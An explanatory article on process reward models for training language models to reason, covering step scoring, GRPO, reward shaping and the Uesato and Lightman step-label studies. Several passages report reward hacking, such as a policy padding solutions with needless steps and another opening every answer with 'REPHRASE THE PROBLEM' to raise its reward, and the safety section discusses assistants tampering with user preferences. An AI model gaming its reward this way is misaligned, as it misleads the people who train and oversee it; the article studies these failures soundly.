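# Process reward models for training language models to reason

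## What is a process reward model, and how does it differ from checking the final answer?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of another model's worked solution to a problem. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the step is to be correct. Checking only the final answer means comparing it with the known answer and ignoring the steps that led to it. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where answers are easy to check and solutions divide naturally into lines.

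Blog posts had contrasted the two kinds of feedback before Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared them experimentally in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from these two papers.

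### How a model learns from scored solutions

Language models solve hard problems more reliably when they write out their reasoning before answering. The written reasoning and the final answer together are called the reasoning trace. The model being trained is called the policy. Given the problem and everything written so far, it assigns probabilities to what comes next.

Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The policy attempts a problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and a checker scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable. This doesn't require anyone to write out a correct solution for the policy to copy.

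"Better" needs a point of comparison. The advantage of an attempt is how far it beat some baseline, and it sets how strongly training pushes that attempt up or down. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second neural network, often about as large as the policy, which has to learn to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the attempts themselves. For each problem the policy writes a group of solutions, and solution i, with reward r_i, gets

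advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight solutions are right and six are wrong, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training raises the probability of each right solution more strongly than it lowers the probability of each wrong one.

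If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the compute used to generate them. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate that if the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Using the recorded solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

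GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward also can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution. It computes one advantage for the whole solution and applies it to every token (the word fragments in which models read and write), so it reinforces or discourages a brilliant line and a blunder equally. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, and it is the main technical reason for wanting step scores. Step scores could also help when every solution in a group is wrong. A right-or-wrong reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but some of the solutions may have better steps than others.

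### Outcome rewards, outcome reward models and process reward models

An outcome reward depends only on the final result and doesn't have to involve a learned model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained R1-Zero on mathematics by having it put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, the developers ran the model's code against prepared test cases.

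Checking the final answer requires a reference answer or tests, and a model facing a new problem has neither. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a model trained to predict whether a solution is correct without them. To train it, developers sample many solutions to problems with known answers and label each one right or wrong based on its final answer.

A PRM has labels for the individual steps. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets the two side by side, and as pieces of software they are close relatives. Both are language models with a small output added for the score, and both can learn from the same kind of loss. For a solution with K steps the PRM's loss is

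−Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ], summed over steps i = 1 to K

where y_i is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not, and p_i is the score that the PRM gives it. Scoring a wrong step at 0.95 costs about 3.0, and scoring it at 0.30 only about 0.36, so training drives the scores of wrong steps down. For an ORM, the usual recipe copies one label, the verdict on the final answer, onto every token of the solution. The real difference between the models is therefore in the labels. A bad step in a solution with a right answer counts as good in the ORM's training data and as bad in the PRM's.

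According to Uesato and colleagues, a policy that maximizes an ORM's score favors the step most likely to lead to a correct final answer, while one that maximizes their PRM's score favors the step least likely to introduce a mistake. This is because their PRM's labels mark whether the solution is correct so far. In mathematics the two objectives usually coincide, but not always.

Researchers choose what counts as a step by convention. Uesato and colleagues split solutions at line breaks, and their annotated solutions to grade-school word problems averaged about six steps. Lightman and colleagues also split at line breaks, after fine-tuning their model to write one step per line to make this easy. In program code, a line is often too small to judge alone, so *FunPRM* (2026) treats a whole function as a step. For an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools or websites, the natural step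 is one action.

The convention is less reliable for long, loosely organised reasoning, in which a model may try an idea, drop it and come back to it. DeepSeek's developers tried PRMs early in their work on R1 but abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), this was partly because it is hard, in general reasoning, to define a fine-grained step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

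### A right answer with a wrong step

Suppose 16 of the 64 pupils in a school walk there, and the problem is to find the fraction who walk, in lowest terms. A policy writes four lines, and a PRM scores them as follows.

| Step | Text | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of the 64 pupils walk to school. | 0.98 |
| 2 | The fraction who walk is 16/64. | 0.95 |
| 3 | Cancel the 6 on top and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4. | 0.30 |
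| 4 | The answer is 1/4. | 0.90 |

The answer of one quarter is correct, but the third line is wrong. Cancelling matching digits is not a valid way to reduce a fraction, and it works here only by luck. The outcome check gives this solution a reward of 1, the same as a solution that divides top and bottom by 16. In GRPO, the digit-cancelling line would get the same positive advantage as every other line, and training would make it more likely.

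The PRM flags the third line, but comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Here that is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 0.25. They also tried using the lowest step score, which here is 0.30. The solution ranks low under both methods.

The product penalizes long solutions even when nothing is wrong with them. Four steps at 0.97 each multiply to 0.89, and twenty multiply to 0.54, while the minimum is 0.97 in both cases. Lightman and colleagues noted this slight bias but kept the product because the choice hardly affected their results. When the PRM picked one solution out of 1,860 per problem, the selected answer was right on 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. With a stricter treatment of steps that annotators had marked "neutral",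 the minimum did better, at 77.8% compared with 77.4%.

Another option is to average the step scores, which *FunPRM* describes as the typical method for choosing among solutions. Averaging penalizes a bad step less, perhaps too little. The digit-cancelling solution averages 0.78, so it would beat a solution with four sound but clumsy steps scored at 0.75 each, even though the clumsy solution has both the higher product and the higher minimum.

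Real models produce solutions of this kind. Uesato and colleagues deliberately chose a bad example from a model trained only on final answers. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

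### Choosing solutions and training on them

A step verifier (another name for a PRM) has two main uses, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the literature the same way. One is to spend more computation when the model answers a question, without changing the model itself. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and the system returns the one that the verifier scores highest. More elaborate versions score unfinished solutions and abandon the poor ones.

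The other use is in training, where the step scores serve as the reward, alone or with the outcome reward. Here the policy changes in response to the scores.

A verifier that works well for best-of-N selection won't necessarily work well as a training reward. In best-of-N, the policy hasn't been trained against the verifier, so the verifier's mistakes matter only when a bad solution happens to trigger one. This becomes more likely as N grows, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out, but selection doesn't change which solutions the policy tends to write. Training does, because it reinforces bad solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly, and the next batch contains more of them. In *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, the policy learned to break simple operations into needless extra steps because that raised its average step score.

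Longer training gives any flaw in a learned reward more chances to come up. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions in each, so such a flaw would have had more than five million chances. DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward model for its reasoning tasks, whether outcome-based or process-based, because such models are open to reward hacking and retraining them to keep up takes substantial resources. In reward hacking, the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

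In the best-known early result, Lightman and colleagues found that a PRM chose solutions better than an ORM did. They kept the policy fixed and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about selecting solutions rather than training the policy.

### The safety argument

Both early papers also favoured process supervision, meaning feedback on each step, for safety reasons. One reason is that a person has to understand a step to label it as good, so the feedback favours reasoning that people can follow. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with training on outcomes alone, which rewards any strategy that reaches a highly rated result, even one that nobody understands. Lightman and colleagues make the stronger claim that process supervision is "inherently safer", because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and does not treat a good outcome as a stand-in for good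 behaviour.

Checking against an answer key easily catches wrong final answers, but it misses wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues say that, for safety, they care most about errors that easy tests miss, so they measured trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. An outcome reward gives these flawed solutions full credit, while a process reward gives them less if its scores are accurate.

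Their third point applies well beyond arithmetic. An assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction could raise its reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, which is a form of tampering with the feedback. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for later changing users' preferences. Training then does not favour the nudge, although nothing prevents it either. Uesato and colleagues presented this as an untested motivation, and their own experiments, on grade-school word problems, could not test it.

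They acknowledge that process feedback requires people to understand a task well enough to judge its steps. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. For example, engineers can optimise a chip layout for power use and area by measuring the result, whereas judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. Safety methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that process supervision had a negative alignment tax because their PRM was also the better verifier. They added that nobody knew how far this result would apply beyond mathematics.

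Process reward models rely largely on two assumptions. The first is that the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that it may not, because most of the computation happens inside the network, and that this caution applies especially where deception is possible. The second is that the person or model scoring a step judges the step itself. If they instead score it by whether it led to a good result, the feedback still depends on outcomes, even though it is given for each step, and no longer protects against tampering.

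## What should the score of a step measure?

Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. scored steps for correctness. Many later papers score a step by the chance of reaching the right answer after it, or by how much the step changed that chance. These targets often agree, but a verifier trained on one can reward steps that a verifier trained on another would penalise.

### Correctness, value and progress

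Take a solution with K steps, and let π be the policy that continues it. For step h, the three targets are:

correctness_h = 1 if step h is valid given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise

value: V_h = the probability that π reaches the right final answer when it continues after step h

progress_h = V_h − V_(h−1)

V_0 is the policy's success rate before it writes anything. Reinforcement learning textbooks call the value of a step its Q-value and the progress its advantage. Correctness depends only on the text, but value and progress also depend on the policy. The same half-finished solution might have a value of 0.9 for a strong policy and 0.1 for a weak one.

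Calling a step correct can mean either that it follows from the earlier steps or that the solution as a whole is still correct once the step is added. A valid deduction from a false earlier line is correct only in the first sense. Uesato and colleagues label such a step wrong.

The values in this table are invented, but they show how the targets come apart.

| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Progress |
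|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying out the problem again | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A false equation that the policy soon notices | No | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| 13 + 10 = 23, in a Game of 24 | Yes | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | No | 0.85 | 0.98 | +0.13 |

The false equation comes from *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). Given 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, a policy wrongly concludes that 10x + 9y = 25. A strong model can notice the error and still find x = 1, y = 7.

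In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The step 13 + 10 = 23 is correct, but it leaves 4, 9 and 23, which cannot make 24.

The digit-cancelling in the earlier school example raises the chance of a right answer, so value and progress both reward it. Because these two targets derive entirely from final answers, the safety argument for process supervision doesn't apply to them. Setlur and colleagues still prefer such targets, arguing that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and that step rewards should be chosen to improve the final result.

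### Outcome labels train a value estimate

Suppose ten solutions in an ORM's training data begin with the same line, and seven of them reach the correct answer. Each line is labeled by whether its whole solution is correct, so this line appears seven times with the label 1 and three times with the label 0. The score that minimizes squared error on these labels is their average, 0.7, which is also the estimated chance of reaching the correct answer from that line.

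*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proves the general result that an ORM that minimises this loss estimates the value of an unfinished solution. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the sampling. Long openings rarely occur twice, so in practice the model has to generalise from similar ones.

Yu and colleagues argued that value works better for choosing among unfinished solutions, even though correctness labels had worked better for judging complete ones. They tested this with beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps only the highest-scoring few after each step. In the Game of 24, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.7% of puzzles with 20 candidates per step. It solved 11% without search, taking the most probable continuation each time, and 11.7% with a majority vote over 100 complete solutions.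 On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a Mistral model of the same size scored 84.7% using search with a value model, a strong result for a small model in 2023.

One weakness of value as a score for an individual step is that it mixes the quality of the step with the quality of everything before it. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a beam search that keeps two partial solutions. One has a value of 0.60, and its three possible next steps lead to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70. The other has a value of 0.30, and its next steps lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. Ranking by value keeps 0.70 and 0.55, both from the first solution, even though the step to 0.55 lowered the value, and discards the step from 0.30 to 0.50, the largest improvement available. Ranking by progress keeps that step and the one from 0.60 to 0.70.

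### Why padding earns nothing under progress rewards

Suppose a policy has a 0.50 chance of solving a problem and writes four steps.

| Step | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Finds a useful substitution | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3. Chooses an awkward route | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 4. Reaches the right answer | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Total | | +0.50 |

The total is the final value minus the starting value, 1 − 0.50. Every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

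(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_K − V_(K−1)) = V_K − V_0

This is called a telescoping sum. Ten more restatements would add nothing to the total, and neither would a deliberate mistake followed by its correction, because the loss and the gain are equal. The intermediate estimates cancel even when they are wrong, provided that the last value is the true outcome.

Using the values themselves as rewards has a very different effect. The solution above would receive a total reward of 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 1.00 = 2.85. A policy that restated the problem six times and then gave a wrong answer would receive 3.00.

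Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language models. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that received a bonus for riding towards its goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state, which for a language model is the problem plus everything written so far. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

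F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Work on reasoning often sets it to 1. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy optimal.

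Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* why the method is harmless. For several standard algorithms, a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and the goal stays the same.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the conditions for tasks with a fixed number of turns:

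- The discount in F must match the discount in the return.
- The potential must be bounded.
- The potential must be zero once the task is over.

The four-step solution satisfies them if Φ is the value of each unfinished solution. At the last step, the policy receives the outcome reward of 1 and the potential drops from 0.60 to 0, so the step's score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, as in the table.

Breaking a condition can change what the policy should do. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on scoring reasoning chains, the potential is a learned score for the quality of the thinking, and it does not return to zero. The differences therefore add up to the score of the finished response, and whether the optimal policy stays the same depends on how the designers combine that score with the outcome reward. A mismatched discount can penalize length. If F uses γ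 = 0.9 while the return is undiscounted, each restatement at a potential of 0.50 lowers the return by 0.05. Bonuses of other forms are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which solutions the policy prefers, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer ones.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. All attempts at a problem start from the same potential, so shaping subtracts the same constant from each attempt's total. If GRPO compares only the totals, eight failed attempts still tie and the policy learns nothing from them. Shaping can help only when the algorithm credits steps separately. *Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, gives up the guarantee for this reason. Its potential reflects partial progress and equals 1 only when the attempt passes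 the task's verifier. Failed attempts that come closer to passing then score higher than those that make little progress, but any passing attempt still outscores any failing one.

### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur and colleagues showed that rewarding a policy for its own progress does not change the direction of the expected update. A standard policy gradient already weights each step by the policy's chance of success after it. Subtracting the chance of success before the step gives the policy's progress, and it leaves the expected update unchanged because that number is the same for every step the policy might have written at that point. Outcome training therefore already reinforces steps according to the policy's own progress. Adding α times the same quantity multiplies the update by 1 + α, as a higher learning rate would. With few samples, a more accurate estimate of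 progress can still reduce noise. A weak policy's own progress is also a poor signal, because it is close to zero everywhere if the policy almost always fails both before and after a step.

They therefore measure progress with a second model, the prover. They judge a step by how much it changes the prover's chance of finishing the solution correctly, and weight the policy's update by

(value of the step under the policy) + α × (progress of the step under the prover)

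They call a verifier that predicts the prover's progress a process advantage verifier (PAV). To train one, they fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on more than 300,000 partial solutions, whose values they estimated by sampling continuations.

This use of progress goes beyond potential-based shaping because each step receives credit only for its own change in the prover's value. If the algorithm instead credited a step with all the progress that followed, the sum would telescope to the final outcome minus a constant, and the prover would again add nothing to the expected update. Crediting steps one at a time adds new information but loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because a step that helps the prover may not help the policy.

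The choice of prover therefore matters. A very weak prover fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from almost every step, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad. In the simultaneous-equations example, the strong prover corrects the false equation, so both the good and bad steps score zero progress. A middling prover succeeds only from the good step.

Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy, assuming exact values and a separately adjustable probability for every step. Up to constants, it is the sum of two terms:

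- the variance of the prover's progress across the steps that the policy might write;
- the average product of the prover's progress and the policy's own progress, which is negative when they tend to disagree.

A good prover separates the policy's steps clearly without ranking them too differently from the policy. The bound does not require the prover to be stronger than the policy.

Giving the policy K attempts instead of one is a convenient way to make a prover. If the policy succeeds from some point with probability q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. If two steps leave the policy with success rates of 0.05 and 0.15, one attempt separates them by 0.10 and four attempts separate them by 0.29. The gap falls to 0.19 with 32 attempts and almost disappears with 128, because the prover then almost always succeeds from either step. In the search experiments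 with the smallest model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's value instead of its progress. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", because a strong prover is likely to succeed after that line and the reward credits the line for that success. The steps after it got worse. When asked for x² + y² − z² + 2xy at x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4, the policy said it would plug in the values and then answered −2 instead of −12. A progress reward gives the opening line no credit, because the prover was just as likely to succeed before it.

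For the search experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH competition problems. Beam search with PAVs was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N selection with an ORM. They report a compute saving of 1.5 to 5 times in the abstract, but 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest in the results section. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one of its own size, which is consistent with the theory.

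After reinforcement learning, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies were more than 7% more accurate with PAVs than with outcome rewards alone, and they needed about a sixth of the training to match the outcome-only accuracy. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies. Each policy overtook its prover within a few updates, but the gains continued. PAV training also preserved variety. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller policy solved more problems than it had before reinforcement learning when trained with PAVs, but fewer when trained on outcomes alone.

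These gains were substantial compared with those of earlier step rewards, which had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2%. They come from small 2024 models with answers limited to 512 tokens, far shorter than the reasoning traces of later models. Setlur and colleagues also had no method for choosing the best prover as the policy changes, and kept theirs fixed.

### Matching the states that led to success

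Estimating value usually means restarting from the same point many times. This is easy with text but impractical for a robot, which cannot return the room to its earlier state at will. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, instead compare the records of past successes and failures. Their reward for taking action a in state s at step h is

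r_h(s, a) = outcome reward + λ × clip(log [w⁺_h(s, a) / w⁻_h(s, a)])

Here w⁺ is how often successful episodes contain that state and action at step h, and w⁻ is the same frequency for failed episodes. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. Exact states never recur in camera images, so the researchers train a classifier to distinguish successful episodes from failed ones and compute the ratio from its output.

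They proved that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward, whichever past episodes supply the frequencies. The proof assumes that each action has a fixed result and that every episode lasts H steps. A state is live if success is still reachable in the time left, and dead otherwise. No successful episode contains a dead state, so the clipped logarithm there is always −β, and the policy receives −λβ at every remaining step whatever it does. From a live state, the bonus is at least −λβ per step, and a policy that goes on to succeed also receives the outcome reward of 1, so succeeding earns at least 1 more than entering a dead state. A live state at the last step is by definition a successful one, and working backwards from there shows that the best policy never moves from a live state to a dead one.

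The bonus is not a difference of potentials, so it doesn't telescope. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' converse, which allows exceptions under stronger assumptions about the environment. Tsao and colleagues assume that each action has a fixed result. By Bayes' rule, the ratio w⁺/w⁻ equals the odds of success after the action divided by the overall odds of success in the recorded episodes. If 20% of episodes succeed overall and 50% succeed after the action, the odds are 0.25 and 1, so the ratio is 4. The score is therefore a form of value, and a policy can collect it repeatedly by remaining in promising states.

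Tsao and colleagues tested the method on robot control. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the starting policy succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time. The method raised average success in each kitchen scene above 80%, and training was faster than with outcome rewards alone. A real robot arm also passed 80% success on three tasks, two of which it failed to learn from outcome rewards. When the researchers trained a robot from demonstrations instead, the method did no better than an older imitation technique that ignores the outcome reward.

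They leave language models to future work. The assumption about actions would hold there, because adding a line to a text always has the same result, but solutions vary in length. Suppose λβ is 0.1, so that each unfamiliar step lowers the score by 0.1. A wrong solution that stops after three unfamiliar steps would score −0.3, while a correct one with twenty would score 1 − 2.0 = −1.0. For the guarantee to hold, short solutions would also have to incur the penalties for the remaining steps, for example by counting every solution as the same number of steps.

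## What did step labels written by people show?

The first step labels came from people, who mostly judged whether each step was correct, not its value or how much progress it made. Uesato and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 labels in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 in 2023. Only the larger study found that step labels made a clearly better verifier than outcome labels, and it involved no reinforcement learning.

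### The first mistake in a grade-school solution

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and the word problems of GSM8K, whose answers are all whole numbers. Annotators saw a problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and everything after it counted as incorrect.

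The part about undoing makes the label depend partly on something close to value. Under this rule, 13 + 10 in the earlier Game of 24 would count as a major mistake because, although the arithmetic is correct, it makes 24 impossible to reach.

The researchers could collect only a few labels, so they focused on hard problems, taking three solutions to each training problem on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Because the dataset was so small, they started their PRM as a copy of their ORM and then trained it on the step labels, so it learned from both outcome and step feedback.

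They also trained several policies, some on outcomes and some on reasoning steps. The most outcome-based policy started with five worked examples in its prompt. It then wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. The most process-based policy learned to imitate human-written GSM8K solutions. Other policies trained on text that a verifier had selected. The ORM selected the best of 96 complete solutions, while the PRM selected the best of 96 candidate next steps, and the policy continued from there. This method, called expert iteration, is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the policy learns to imitate the selected text but gets no direct signal to avoid the rest.

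At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a verifier chose among them. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. To measure trace error, annotators read 200 solutions with correct answers from each system.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
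| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then right final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Solutions picked by the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then solutions picked by the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then steps picked by the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

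Outcome and process feedback led to similar final-answer error, although outcome feedback needed only one to four tokens of human input per problem and imitation needed hundreds. Reasoning errors differed much more. Uesato and colleagues report a best trace error of 12.4% for reinforcement learning directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their process-based method.

The 12.4% trace error came from a policy that had never trained on human-written solutions. A policy that trained first on such solutions and then on correct final answers had a trace error of 3.7% when the ORM chose its solutions. Much of the difference in that comparison therefore came from the human-written solutions and from having a learned verifier choose the output.

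The step labels added little. With the imitation policy, replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered final-answer error by 0.7 points and trace error by 0.9 points. In reinforcement learning, the ORM did slightly better than the PRM on both measures. When each policy wrote a single solution by always choosing the most probable token, final-answer error was 31.2% after training with the ORM, 34.4% with the PRM and 35.0% with final answers alone. All three policies started from imitation.

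The trace error rates are also uncertain, because the two annotators who read each solution often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if an error counts only when both annotators found it, and rises to 22.8% if one annotator is enough. The 3.8% ranges from 0.5% to 7.1% in the same way, so the two ranges overlap.

### How an ORM came to check steps

The ORM performed about as well as the PRM because it had learned to judge steps in much the same way. Averaged over all steps, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

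This follows partly from how outcome labels work. If a solution first goes wrong in its sixth line, the first five lines are also labeled "incorrect". But the ORM can't predict the mistake from those lines, so it tends to score them as good, which matches the step labels.

This can't explain the result at the last step, where there is nothing left to predict. The two kinds of label differ there only when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, and the ORM's predictions still matched the step labels better. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a network to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given. This would also explain why training on solutions picked by the ORM, instead of on all solutions with right answers, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

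They warn against generalising from this. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so outcome labels carry a lot of information about steps. The safety argument for process supervision concerns cases where bad behaviour can improve the measured result, and in those cases an ORM would be less likely to learn the same thing.

### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and a much stronger policy, which they had fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4. Their annotators gave each step one of three labels:

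- Positive, for a step that is correct and reasonable.
- Negative, for a step that is incorrect or unreasonable.
- Neutral, for an ambiguous step, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid.

Labeling a step neutral let the researchers decide later whether to count it as good or bad. OpenAI's instructions also required a good step to be easy to check, in about 30 seconds, so the labels partly measure how easily a person can follow the reasoning.

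One of the labelled solutions is to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The annotator rated the first two lines, which state the goal and propose factoring both numbers, as neutral. The annotator rated the third line negative. It gives 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, but the correct factorization is 2⁶ × 5⁵. The remaining thirteen lines have no labels because annotators stopped at the first mistake.

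Stopping there kept the comparison with outcome labels simple. For a fully correct solution, both kinds of feedback give the same information. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Stopping there also kept the amount of work similar, since an annotator without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

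The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough problems, the researchers moved 4,500 from MATH's test set into the training data and tested their models on the remaining 500.

The researchers also chose which solutions to label, a technique called active learning. Labeling a solution with an obvious mistake that the PRM already catches largely wastes an annotator's time, so the researchers looked for convincing wrong-answer solutions, which end in a wrong answer but still receive a high score from the current PRM. Apart from occasional grading errors, the PRM must be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions. The researchers retrained the PRM several times during the collection and used each new version to find the next batch.

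Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes labelling about 2.6 times more data-efficient. The figure comes from a simulation that used labels from their large PRM instead of human ones, because repeating the human labelling with a different selection rule would have cost too much. A small verifier scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions it rated most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Retraining the small verifier between rounds, as in the real collection, made the process unstable and brought no improvement, for reasons the researchers could not find.

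### What the larger dataset showed

With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the PRM selected a correct answer on 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM led at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose.

The step labels trained only the verifier, not the policy that wrote the solutions, so the abstract's claim that a "process-supervised model" solves 78% of problems is easy to misread.

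The PRM and ORM had also trained on very different data. The ORM learned from 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as the PRM, whose solutions were carefully selected. For a fairer test, the researchers trained small verifiers on identical solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and changed only the labels. The large PRM again labeled solutions in place of the annotators. One group of verifiers trained on its step labels, another on its label for each whole solution, and a third on labels from checking the final answer.

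Step labels produced the best verifiers at every dataset size. Among the outcome labels, the large PRM's verdicts worked better than final-answer checks because they could penalize a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Step labels therefore helped in at least two ways, by locating mistakes and by not rewarding lucky answers. This comparison is the strongest evidence in either study that step labels train a better verifier, though a model supplied the labels.

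The researchers also tried the large verifiers on recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

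American high-school students take AP exams for university credit, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. The PRM scored highest on all four tests, while the ORM did worse than majority voting on the three AP exams. One question is worth more than two percentage points on the 45-question exams, so the overall result is more reliable than the separate rows. The overall result suggests that what the PRM learned from MATH carried over at least to neighbouring subjects.

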